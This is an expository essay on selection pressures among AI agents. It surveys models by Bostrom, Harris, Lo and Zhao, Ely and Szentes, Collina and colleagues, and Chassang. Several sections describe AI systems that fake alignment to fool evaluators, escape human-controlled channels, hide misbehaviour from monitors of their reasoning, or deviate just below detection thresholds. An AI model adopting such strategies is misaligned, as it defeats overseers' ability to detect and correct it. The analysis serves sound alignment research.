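The large gift permanently lowers the second agent's share of total wealth by a few percentage points. Spending an extra percentage point of its wealth every year makes little difference over a decade but eventually reduces that share to almost nothing. The agent still grows richer in absolute terms. If the annual return is 5 percent, the agent that reinvests 98 percent of its wealth each year becomes about 17 times richer in a century.

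The space probe's instruction requires something close to a one-time use of resources, but other values take resources repeatedly because agents have to honour them throughout the competition. An agent that won't exploit anyone has to refrain now as well as in the distant future, and an agent that protects people has to keep them alive the whole time. Careful agents may also devote more resources to reflection, or to making sure that their successors share their values.

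These costs are different from the difficulty of building an aligned system. Once researchers have found a method for giving an AI a certain goal, others can often copy it cheaply. But the alignment cost that comes from the goal's content remains even if the method works perfectly.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised another continuing disadvantage for deferential AI. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes also respects the user's mistakes, while a rival can plan around them. Christiano answered that a user's wishes, properly understood, include gaining influence and staying in control of it, so a deferential AI could still compete. That answer holds if the user delegates broadly. But if a customer insists on approving every purchase, the agent has to wait each time, and a rival can act in the meantime.

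### Values that cannot wait

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a future population of uploads, human minds running as software. Some hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, writing and eventually personal decisions. Others prefer to do these things themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables for pleasure. Bostrom calls the second kind "eudaemonic" agents. They keep their consciousness and their hobbies, but they are less efficient, so they lose ground to agents that care only about fitness.

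An agent that values gardening could respond by hiring the modules now and gardening after the competition ends, but this may not work. Bostrom points out that agents which stay competitive may have to keep their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". If the competition never ends, postponing a value amounts to giving it up. An upload that has handed its decisions to a hired module may also no longer want to garden.

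*On Evolved Values*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, goes further and predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless a strong civilisation-wide government stops evolution. Selection can only produce this outcome if agents with different values behave differently. If an agent that wants hospitals expands as fast as one that wants to reproduce, selection favours neither, and their shares will change only through chance or changes in what their descendants want. The prediction is more convincing for values that use up resources every year.

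Competition can also waste resources that all the competitors would rather keep. The hospital-builder and the paperclip-maker might both burn most of a galaxy's fuel to reach the next one slightly sooner. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down. An agent that values expansion for its own sake would not sign, because it wants to burn the fuel to go faster. The others then have to match its speed, stop it by force, or accept a shrinking share.

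Training might unintentionally produce such an agent if growth always accompanied reward, just as the agent in the coin game learned to run right. The resulting agent would have an advantage only when growing faster conflicts with every other use of the resources.

### Goals that stop, expire or forbid

A satiable agent stops saving when it has enough. Suppose it starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5 percent a year and wants an income of 10 units a year forever. It reinvests everything until it has 200 units, which takes a little over 14 years, and then spends all it earns. A rival that starts with the same wealth and earns the same return, but never stops reinvesting, has about 13,150 units after a century. The satiable agent still has 200 units, which provide all the income it wants but make up only 1.5 percent of their combined wealth.

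The same thing happens more slowly to agents whose desire for more weakens as they consume more but never disappears. For example, two equally patient agents might live in an economy that grows by 5 percent a year. Consuming 1 percent more lowers the value of the next unit by 1 percent for the first agent and by 2 percent for the second. Once the first agent holds nearly all the wealth, the interest rate is just high enough for its consumption to grow by 5 percent a year. At that rate, the second agent chooses to increase its consumption by only about 2.5 percent a year, so its share shrinks even though it is just as patient. This is one way Blume and Easley's result can fail in a growing economy.

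Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the total falls towards zero. He considers the second a disaster too, because fitness-maximisers would use up resources that could have served something worthwhile. The satiable agent itself loses nothing by having a small share, as long as its 200 units are safe. But if it has to defend them against a rival with 13,150, more wealth becomes useful again, and it has a reason to keep growing. A satiable goal therefore restrains an agent only if the agent expects to remain secure.

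A Friday deadline, like a limit on quantity, stops the chair-buying agent but not its owner, who can invest the savings and start another agent. If each order takes five days and setting up a new agent takes one more, the owner completes 500 orders in 3,000 days, while a rival whose agent never stops completes 600. If the two owners start with equal capital and every order adds 1 percent to it, they end up with 27 and 73 percent of their combined capital. Cutting the restart to a few seconds would remove nearly all of this disadvantage, and the agent would still have no aims beyond Friday.

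A rule's effect on an agent's growth depends on whether it governs how the agent gets its resources or what it finally does with them. An agent told to "spend the profits on hospitals" can postpone the spending, but "do not deceive suppliers" applies to every deal, so an agent that keeps this rule cannot copy a rival's strategy of lying. The income it gives up depends on how often a lie would succeed and how much it would bring in, less whatever the agent gains from being trusted. If lies are rarely profitable, the agent may resemble the one that reinvests 98.9 percent and still has 38 percent of the wealth after 500 years.

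### If property is secure

Secure property protects what restrained agents already own, but it doesn't guarantee them a share of what is still unclaimed. Suppose they hold half of everything owned so far, and 99 times as much is unclaimed. If faster rivals claim all of it, the restrained agents keep everything they had but end up with 0.5 percent of the total.

Bostrom doubts that property would be perfectly secure, since powerful agents could take it by force or obtain laws that favour them. The market would also provide too little of goods that everyone shares. For example, a million people might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, but nobody pays because each knows that one contribution makes hardly any difference.

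Bostrom proposes changing what counts as fit, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising eudaemonic agents. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power, could control evolution for long, but acknowledges that it might become a permanent oppressive regime. The argument is strongest when restraint puts agents at a large, continuing disadvantage and the competition never ends. If the disadvantage is small or the competition is short, restrained agents can keep a substantial share without a singleton.

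### If growth runs out

Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One keeps a rule that lowers its growth rate by a fraction k, and its unrestrained rival multiplies its resources by a factor G before growth stops. The restrained agent's resources grow by a factor of G^(1 − k), so it ends up with G^(−k) times as much as its rival. If G is a million and k is 1 percent, it has 87 percent as much as its rival, or 47 percent of their combined resources. Its share of the combined resources falls to 20 percent if k is 10 percent, and to 0.1 percent if k is 50 percent.

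A limit to growth therefore limits the damage a small handicap can do. In the space example, the expansion of the universe sets such a limit, because most galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. But this reasoning assumes that being slightly slower means getting slightly less. Where the first to arrive takes everything, as with a single large government contract, a competitor that is one day late can get nothing.

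Agents also have to recognise when the contest is over. A patient agent that starts spending too early falls behind, and one that is never sure the contest has ended may keep saving forever. Uncertainty about the end therefore favours the agents that delay spending longest.

### If successors inherit goals exactly

Small errors in passing on a goal can remove it from a population even when the goal puts its holders at no disadvantage. If one in a thousand descendants loses the goal in each generation and none regains it, 37 percent of the population still has it after 1,000 generations.

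Software has an advantage here over animals, because error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes extremely rare. But Bostrom notes that an agent can also change through learning, upgrades, or new combinations of modules. One safeguard would be to give trusted agents, perhaps an earlier copy of the same agent, the power to undo changes the original would not have approved. These checks take time, so they are a continuing burden.

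*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors. Each program can produce entirely new designs and never repeats an old one. A program's fitness is the computing power humans give its descendants. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, because a program may design worse successors.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation over the long run. A program that does poorly now but designs excellent successors can have a high exponent, just as a saver gives up consumption now to be richer later. The exponent stays the same if restraint lowers fitness for a thousand generations and then ends, but if restraint lowers fitness by 1 percent forever, the exponent falls by 1 percent and the lineage's share tends to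 zero against an unrestrained rival.

A handicap that fades may still be fatal if it fades too slowly. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage has a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t, while its rival's fitness is always 1. The handicap is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. Both lineages have the same exponent, but after 99 generations the handicapped lineage is a hundredth of its rival's size, and its share keeps falling towards zero. If the handicaps were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the lineage would never fall below half its rival's size and would keep at least a third of the population.

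Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, under which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that will only ever copy itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, the population's average fitness converges to that limit. Locking stops a goal from drifting within its own line but does not protect it from fitter lines. For example, a restrained locked program with a fitness of 0.99 still loses population share to an unrestrained one with a fitness of 1.00, even though both pass on their goals perfectly.

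When inheritance is less reliable, the slower type can win. Harris describes a result from biology called "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type beats a fitter one because its mutated offspring remain viable. Suppose one AI design multiplies by 100 per generation but only 60 percent of its successors work, while another multiplies by 80 and 95 percent of its successors work. They grow by factors of 60 and 76, so the second wins. Carefully checking successors can therefore raise net growth if it prevents errors that would have produced useless systems, but not if those errors would have produced systems that work well without their predecessors' restraint.

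In Harris's model, AIs can't communicate with each other or adapt their designs to how humans behave. Humans control computing power, so they can change how much restraint lowers a program's fitness. Giving the restrained program 2 percent more computing power would raise its fitness from 0.99 to about 1.01, and it would then take over. Programs that only appear restrained might also get the extra computing power. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine capability, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment, but it is hard to design such a task to test whether a program keeps a rule when nobody is watching.

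## When humans reward or rescue well-behaved AI

In Harris's account, humans can keep restrained programs competitive by giving them extra computing power. This works only if people can tell which programs are restrained, and only while the programs need what people give them. Samuel Butler assumed that machines would always need people to exist, and reasoned that they would therefore treat people kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and find that dependence is not enough, because selection favours AI that helps people only if people direct their own help towards the AI that helped them.

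### Alignment as insurance

An instance in this model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An *aligned* instance uses a fraction c of its resources (the alignment cost) on a service to people, such as public health work, while a *self-directed* instance uses all its resources to make more instances. Each lineage passes on a probability of taking the aligned action, and its instances choose independently. If the probability is 20 percent, about a fifth of the lineage's instances are aligned at any time.

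In a normal generation, each self-directed instance finances m new ones. But with probability p, the whole lineage suffers a shock, such as a fault in the weights that all copies share, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Each instance then has h_A successors through the lineage's own recovery systems, and h_H more if people restore it. In normal generations, people may also reward an instance with resources worth a fraction B of its usual yield.

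People sometimes help the wrong instances. They help an aligned instance with probability s, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

| Average successors | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
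| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Suppose that shocks come in 2 percent of generations and that the alignment penalty is 10 percent. People give no rewards but target their rescues perfectly, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The table below shows the size of lineages after 50 generations with one shock, compared with an imaginary lineage that has no alignment penalty and that people restore in full.

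| Aligned share of the lineage | Relative size after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (dies in the shock) |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

A lineage with no aligned instances is wiped out by the shock, because people restore none of it. A fully aligned lineage survives intact but has a 10 percent disadvantage in each of the other 49 generations. The best mixture is 20 percent aligned instances, which insure the lineage against the shock while the rest avoid that disadvantage. This result follows from the same Brennan and Lo lemma that produced mixed behaviour among copies that share a risk.

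An agent that always serves people, as a norm-following agent would, therefore loses to a lineage that serves them a fifth of the time. In the model, "alignment" also refers only to the instances' behaviour, not their goals.

### How much alignment selection favours

The main theorem covers three cases. If people help at random (s = 1/2), selection favours no alignment. If targeting is better than random and rB is at least c, it favours full alignment. In between, when targeting is better than random but rB is less than c, the aligned share that grows fastest is

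f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or the nearest possible share if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Lo and Zhao call the terms *hedge*, *leakage* and *substitution*. The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the net cost. Leakage is the rescue that self-directed instances get by mistake, without paying for it. Substitution is the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human rescue less valuable.

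Without rewards, the hedge term is simply p/c. With the same shock probability of 0.02 and cost of 0.1, it is 20 percent, and the other terms can only lower it:

- If people target with 90 percent accuracy, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 12 percent, which leaves an aligned share of about 8 percent.
- If accuracy is below about 86 percent, the share is zero.
- If targeting is perfect but the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share is about 10 percent. It reaches zero once the lineage's own capacity is about a fifth of the human one.

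Rewards have a much larger effect. At 90 percent accuracy, a reward of 5 percent of an instance's yield raises the aligned share from 8 to 21 percent, and a reward of 10 percent raises it to 89 percent. At 12.5 percent, rB equals c, and selection favours full alignment even if shocks are extremely rare. An aligned instance then gives up 10 percent of its yield and gets back 11.25 percent on average, while a self-directed one gets an average of 1.25 percent from mistaken rewards. The condition resembles the rule for kin selection, except that r measures targeting instead of relatedness.

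It also resembles an ordinary purchase, since people are paying slightly more than the service costs. The insurance mechanism matters mainly for good behaviour that nobody pays for directly, such as honesty towards a supplier. It works only if somebody notices that behaviour and remembers it when deciding what to restore. A developer that restores its most profitable model after an outage, whatever the model did for the public, is selecting for profit rather than good behaviour.

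The figures above also assume that instances choose independently, although copies of one model may well react alike to the same situation. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out what happens if all copies in a lineage always make the same choice. Mixing then gives no protection, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same shock probability and cost, a lineage that cannot restore itself becomes fully aligned only if people target with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. Even if people target perfectly, alignment disappears once the lineage's own recovery capacity exceeds 0.6 percent of the human one.

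### Benefits that every lineage shares

Butler's argument does not account for competition between machines. Suppose one lineage spends 10 percent of its resources on improving public health. People become more productive and build twice as many data centres, which they open to all AI systems equally. The helpful lineage grows faster as a result, but so do its rivals, which spent nothing on public health. The ratio of the helpful lineage's size to a self-directed rival's falls by 10 percent in every normal generation. After 50 such generations, it has fallen to half a percent of its starting value.

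A lineage therefore gains an advantage only from help that its rivals do not get. General gratitude towards AI, or a boom in AI investment, gives the systems that earned it no advantage over the rest. In this model, a customer who renews one honest agent's contract promotes honesty more than a much larger public subsidy for all agents does.

### How dependence and targeting wear away

A lineage can protect itself by putting resources into its own recovery systems instead of into serving people. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each unit of resources put into serving people brings 9 units of extra restoration after a shock. As long as a unit put into the lineage's own recovery systems brings less than that, selection favours devoting about 4.5 percent of resources to people and nothing to recovery. Once it brings slightly more than 9, selection favours moving the entire 4.5 percent to recovery.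 Alignment then disappears abruptly, even though the lineage is as well protected as before.

Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount of computing power, the help available to each instance shrinks as the number of AIs grows. With perfect targeting and the earlier shock probability and cost, selection favours an aligned share of 18 percent when a lineage's recovery capacity is 2 percent of the human one. If the AI population grows tenfold, the lineage's capacity becomes equal to 20 percent of what people can offer each instance, and the favoured share falls to less than 1 percent. Population growth matters less for repairs that can be shared, such as a software patch that fixes every copy at once.

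People may also stop targeting their help, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and everyone may benefit from the resulting good behaviour. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target and those who help at random. With a shock probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.1, and lineages that cannot restore themselves, more than 71 percent of people must target perfectly before selection favours any alignment. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who target do work that others avoid, and their share of the population falls towards zero. If some of the benefit goes only to those who target, targeting can spread, but usually only if enough people do it at the start.

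In the model, these habits pass from one human generation to the next, which is far too slow to explain how customers choose AI products. Firms copy each other's purchasing rules much faster, and a firm that skips expensive audits has the same advantage over one that pays for them. But firms can also share the cost of audits, and a regulator can require every firm to contribute. The model leaves out both possibilities, although its conclusion recommends institutions that would organize such efforts.

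Some alignment may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If one unit of each has an equally large effect, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need an aligned share above 50 percent, but selection might favour a share of only 20 percent.

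The outcome can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, people needed an aligned share of at least 32 percent. When five shocks happened in the first human generation, AI grew slowly enough for the human population to expand. The larger population could rescue more AI, which pushed the aligned share above the threshold. From the same start but with only one shock, AI grew too fast and the human population declined towards zero. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs. People have some protection if AI depends completely on them for rescue, because the AI population then shrinks when the human population does.

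### Penalties that favour the appearance of compliance

People can also punish AI systems that behave badly, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty. The self-directed type ignores the penalty, and the compliant type gives up 10 percent of its growth to serve people. The *display* type remains self-directed but gives up 15 percent to look aligned. The *escape* type gives up 20 percent to spread through channels that people don't control. Evaluators misjudge the compliant and self-directed types 10 percent of the time, and they always mistake the display type for an aligned one. The table gives each type's growth relative to that of an unpenalized self-directed type.

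| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

With these numbers, compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range, bad behaviour still gives systems an advantage, and above it, each false accusation harms honest systems so much that they fall behind those that specialise in looking honest.

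Better evaluation removes the upper limit. If evaluators halve their errors to 5 percent, compliance beats display even under the maximum penalty, by 0.855 to 0.850. But if display lowers a system's payoff by only 8 percent, it beats compliance at any penalty. The result depends on how hard good behaviour is to fake. It is also pessimistic, because it rests on evaluators never catching a display. If they sometimes did, faking would become riskier as penalties rose.

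In Harris's model, selection can favour deception alongside real capability, so a system's ability is not evidence that it is honest. In Lo and Zhao's model, the deceptive type replaces the compliant one because people tried to enforce compliance. They cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as a real example of this pressure. The experimenters penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong optimisation the models learned to hide the misbehaviour.

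Good behaviour produced by penalties can fade once the penalties end. If alignment puts systems at a 5 percent disadvantage in each AI generation, people help at random, and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in 50 AI generations, taken here as one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still direct some of their help to aligned systems. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87 percent during the first human generation before falling towards 48, 38 and 20 percent. The median time to get close to those levels was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, so anyone auditing the systems soon after the penalties ended would have greatly overestimated how many would stay aligned.

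### Self-promoting machines and their price

In an economic model that Hadfield and Koh summarise, buyers who cannot tell machines apart end up with machines that make only more machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) explains this through prices. Each machine runs on electricity and has a fixed program that makes it produce h copies of itself and then turn any remaining output into goods for people. The best program makes exactly one copy, so each machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its output for people. Firms decide how much electricity to give each machine, so they can always unplug it.

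If buyers can read the programs, the market can solve the problem. Machines that make too many copies of themselves sell for nothing, so a firm would lose money by giving them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot read the programs, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. A machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself then spreads, because its extra copies sell for as much as any other machine even though they will produce less for people. In the only stable outcome, machines make only their own replacements, leaving nothing for people to consume.

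Ely and Szentes prove that this remains the only stable outcome even when buyers can monitor machines almost perfectly, because a small deviation brings a small advantage and an even smaller risk of detection. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most 0.1 in either direction, and large errors are rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1.05 copies is detected 12.5 percent of the time. If people destroy the copies whenever that happens, its line multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 per generation and dies out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5 percent of the time, so its line grows by a factor of 1.005 per generation.

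Better monitoring doesn't change the result, but it can greatly delay it. The line of 1.01-copy machines doubles about every 140 generations. If the largest possible error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, about the best a deviant can do is make 1.0001 copies, and doubling takes about 14,000 generations. The proof also requires the chance of an error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its largest possible size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01-copy machine would be detected 5 percent of the time, and its line would shrink.

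This also exposes a weakness in the more hopeful thresholds above. Lo and Zhao still find some alignment at 90 percent targeting accuracy, but in their model an instance is either aligned or self-directed, and people identify both equally well. If AI can become slightly more self-directed with each generation, people may be 90 percent accurate on obvious cases but close to chance on the small steps that lead to them.

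Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomed an early draft because "we finally have a model" of some of these claims, and suggested several changes. Rising costs could stop machines from copying themselves indefinitely. People could offer machines better contracts as well as destroying the mutants they detect, and mutants could spread at the expense of other machines rather than of humans. Rising costs would probably not change the result, because electricity is already in fixed supply in the model. Each additional machine therefore adds less output, which limits the number of machines but does not favour the useful ones. Contracts could matter more, but only if the machines responded to incentives, and the model's machines run fixed programs.

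### When rival providers are biased in different ways

Users can sometimes get good service from AI providers even when none of the providers share their goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who relies on an AI model for information before making decisions. Each provider wants to influence those decisions and commits in advance to how its model will behave. The user then tests all the models and adopts the one that serves them best.

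In their example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. There are two companies, and each one's drug is right for half of the patients. The doctor values a correct prescription at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Each company starts from the same values, but adds 0.8 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.8 when the doctor prescribes its rival's. If the doctor uses company A's model and it recommends A's drug for every patient, half of the prescriptions are right. Company A's average payoff is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and company B's is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

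Company B can do better by offering an honest model. The doctor switches to it, every prescription is right, and the biases cancel out, so B's payoff rises to 1. The dishonest arrangement is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Competition gives the doctor honest advice even though neither company has become less biased.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. In any equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1. The proof is by contradiction. If the user were doing worse than this, any provider could win the user by offering the ideal model. In equilibrium no provider prefers to do so, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as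 the ideal one. The weighted average of their utilities must then be at least as high under the current outcome. Because that average plus the constant is within ε of the user's utility, the user can be at most 2ε worse off than under the ideal outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

The guarantee fails if all providers are biased in the same direction. If both companies also profit when patients take drugs they don't need, no weighting of their interests cancels that bias. The guarantee also protects only the user, so a buyer who is happy for an agent to deceive suppliers will, in equilibrium, get an agent that deceives them well.

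Collina and colleagues acknowledge several other strong assumptions. Providers must find an equilibrium of a very complicated game. They must also commit to fixed models, an assumption that fits today's static weights better than agents that keep changing. Users must draw correct conclusions from the models' outputs and use the models optimally. Customers who never discover a failure can't do this.

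The result also assumes a single user or a group with identical preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. A similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor their models to each one. But if each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful. A provider may withhold a fact that would help most users if it would also lead some of them to act against the provider's interests.

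This leaves biased providers in the market with their goals unchanged. They behave well because customers can test them and leave. If one company bought all its rivals, the biased advice could return even though nobody's goals had changed.

### What anyone has measured

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their figure of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation comes from the approximate length of training cycles. They have no measured values for how often shocks occur, the cost of alignment, targeting accuracy or either side's capacity for restoration. In particular, there is no record of a correlated failure that eliminated every AI instance except any that someone restored.

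They instead drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 percent of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4 percent. A reward of 20 percent raised the share with enough alignment for human survival to 36.4 percent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities of real outcomes, but they suggest that rewards would be worth measuring early. A firm could estimate its targeting accuracy by planting known good and bad agents among its suppliers' products and recording which contracts it renews. Ely and Szentes estimate no parameters either.

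Collina and colleagues ran some tests of the condition on providers' biases. They made 100 artificial "providers" by rewording a prompt for a language model, then compared their scores with a target set of judgments. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single provider on 1,000 ethical scenarios, and about 75 percent less on film ratings. Combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain.

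These tests measured average squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error. A combination can fit most questions well and still fail on the few where every provider shares an interest. The survey data also record the opinions models express, which may be weak evidence of what their makers want customers to buy.

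## Agents that refuse to deal with rule-breakers

Honest agents would depend less on people's rewards if other agents rewarded them too. Suppose suppliers also use AI agents, which refuse to sell to any purchasing agent that has lied to one of them. A liar could then lose more business than its lies bring in, even if no person ever checks. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether this kind of norm enforcement could keep a population of AI agents serving people. In the paper's model, people write the agents' initial principles and have no control afterwards. Economists and anthropologists have long studied the same mechanism among humans, and some of the difficulties they found also arise among AI agents.

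### Sanctions among strangers

Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating themselves, but in a large market the victim may never meet the cheater again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested agents can still cooperate if cheating one of them brings sanctions from others, and that this can work even when each agent knows only its own experience. In the mechanism that Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, every agent cooperates until somebody cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. A patient agent prefers not to cheat first because the cheating would spread quickly. If 1,000 agents pair off at random each round, a single cheater turns nearly two-thirds of them into cheaters within ten rounds. Among a million agents, the same spread takes twenty rounds.

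The threat is fragile because an agent that cheats for no good reason sets off the same collapse. Wolitzky describes a theorem for large populations in which agents can't recognise each other. If each agent has even a small independent chance of being a type that always cheats, average payoffs end up close to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the others are. A market open to anyone's AI agents will surely contain a few that always cheat.

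Kandori's other result is more useful here. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates labels systematically. Online ratings are labels of this kind, but a cheat can return under a new name unless newcomers have to trade on poor terms for a while. Sellers on eBay also used to retaliate against bad ratings by giving the buyers bad ratings, until the company stopped allowing this in 2008.

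### Who punishes the agents that don't punish?

An agent that refuses a deal also gives up whatever it would have gained from it. An agent that keeps the rule itself but deals with anyone benefits from an orderly market without giving up deals to maintain it. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, discuss these "second-order free riders", the standard objection to explaining cooperation by punishment alone. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that even where punishing is advantageous at first, it can't become more than modestly common, because cooperators who don't punish exploit those who do.

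One solution is to also punish free riders who still deal with rule-breakers. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can sustain other behavior as well as cooperation. Suppose that following a rule lowers an agent's payoff by 1, while breaking it, or dealing with someone who has broken it, lowers the payoff by 3. Everyone then does better by following the rule, whether it forbids deceiving suppliers or selling to newcomers. These payoffs don't depend on whether the rule benefits anyone, so enforcement can preserve a harmful norm as firmly as a good one.

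In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a computer model of second-level enforcement, in which agents also punish those who fail to punish rule-breakers. He called this a metanorm. *The evolution of metanorms* replicated the model and broadly supported its results. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) got the opposite results in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* when they ran Axelrod's model for longer or slightly changed some parameters.

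In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson gave a reason why people might punish rule-breakers even when doing so harms themselves. Altruists are always at a disadvantage because they are always helping, but punishers lose out only when there is someone to punish, so their disadvantage shrinks as rule-breakers become rare. Competition between groups can then offset the remaining disadvantage, because groups with punishers cooperate better. Chassang points out that AI alignment is a harder case, because what AI agents give to people doesn't help the agents themselves grow. A group that follows the rule perfectly therefore still grows more slowly than a selfish one.

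### The farming game

In Chassang's game, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each farm plants a crop and meets a random farm of the other kind. If both agree to trade, they brew beer. Each decides how much of its beer to send to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors' offspring replace them in proportion to what each survivor invested. A new farm inherits its parent's rules. Beer sent to people can't fund expansion, so all of it is an alignment cost.

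Farms can enforce rules because they see each other's rules before they agree to trade. Unlike Kandori's agents, who calculate, farms act on the rules they inherited, so the prospect of a boycott doesn't deter them. A boycott works only by depriving farms with bad rules of trade, so that those rules die out of the population.

Suppose each trade gives a farm one unit of beer, and plain altruists trade with everyone and send half their beer to people. A lone selfish farm among 99 altruists invests 1 unit while each altruist invests 0.5. If every farm is replaced each generation, the ratio of selfish farms to altruists doubles each generation, and selfish farms outnumber altruists after seven generations.

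If farms also follow the rule "trade only with farms that share", a selfish farm finds no partners. But these enforcers will still trade with a lenient farm, one that shares but trades with anyone, so it does as well as they do. Whenever a selfish farm appears, the lenient farm does better than the enforcers because it has an extra trading partner. As lenient farms become more common, selfish farms can trade again. Adding the rule "trade only with farms that check their partners" creates the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms follow the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite chain of enforcement rules can break down, starting with the last rule. An entirely selfish population, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable.

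The remedy is a rule that also covers itself. A *norm enforcer* shares, checks that its partners share and enforce, and rejects any partner that lacks this same rule. Dropping any part of the package now costs a farm its partners. Let s be the fraction of beer that norm enforcers send to people and u the fraction of farms that are selfish. An enforcer trades only with other enforcers and invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average. A selfish farm trades only with its own kind and invests u. The enforcers are ahead as long as

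u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

which is one third when they share half. With 20 percent selfish farms, an enforcer invests 0.4 and a selfish farm 0.2. With 40 percent, the figures are 0.3 and 0.4, and the enforcers lose.

Chassang allows for a strict version in which farms reject any partner whose rules differ at all from their own. Farms following this version would reject a farm with a better rule as reliably as they would reject a selfish one.

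### Why the rule fails in a finite population

Evolutionary stability tests whether a very large population can resist one small invasion. In a finite population, a few invaders can by chance grow past the tipping point, and new ones keep arriving. Stochastic stability accounts for this by fixing the population size, giving every farm a small chance of changing type in each period, and calculating the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the chance of change does.

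With two types and very rare changes, the population is nearly always uniform, so the long-run outcome depends on how often a single newcomer takes over. Chassang derives both probabilities for N farms. A selfish newcomer takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1), and a norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1). With ten farms and half the beer shared, these are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. The second is 512 times smaller, so in the long run the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time.

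Norm enforcers are at a disadvantage when they are rare because they still share and refuse trades. When they are 10 percent of the population, each invests 0.05 on average, while a selfish farm invests 0.9. Being rare handicaps selfish farms much less. When they are the 10 percent, they invest 0.1 and norm enforcers invest 0.45.

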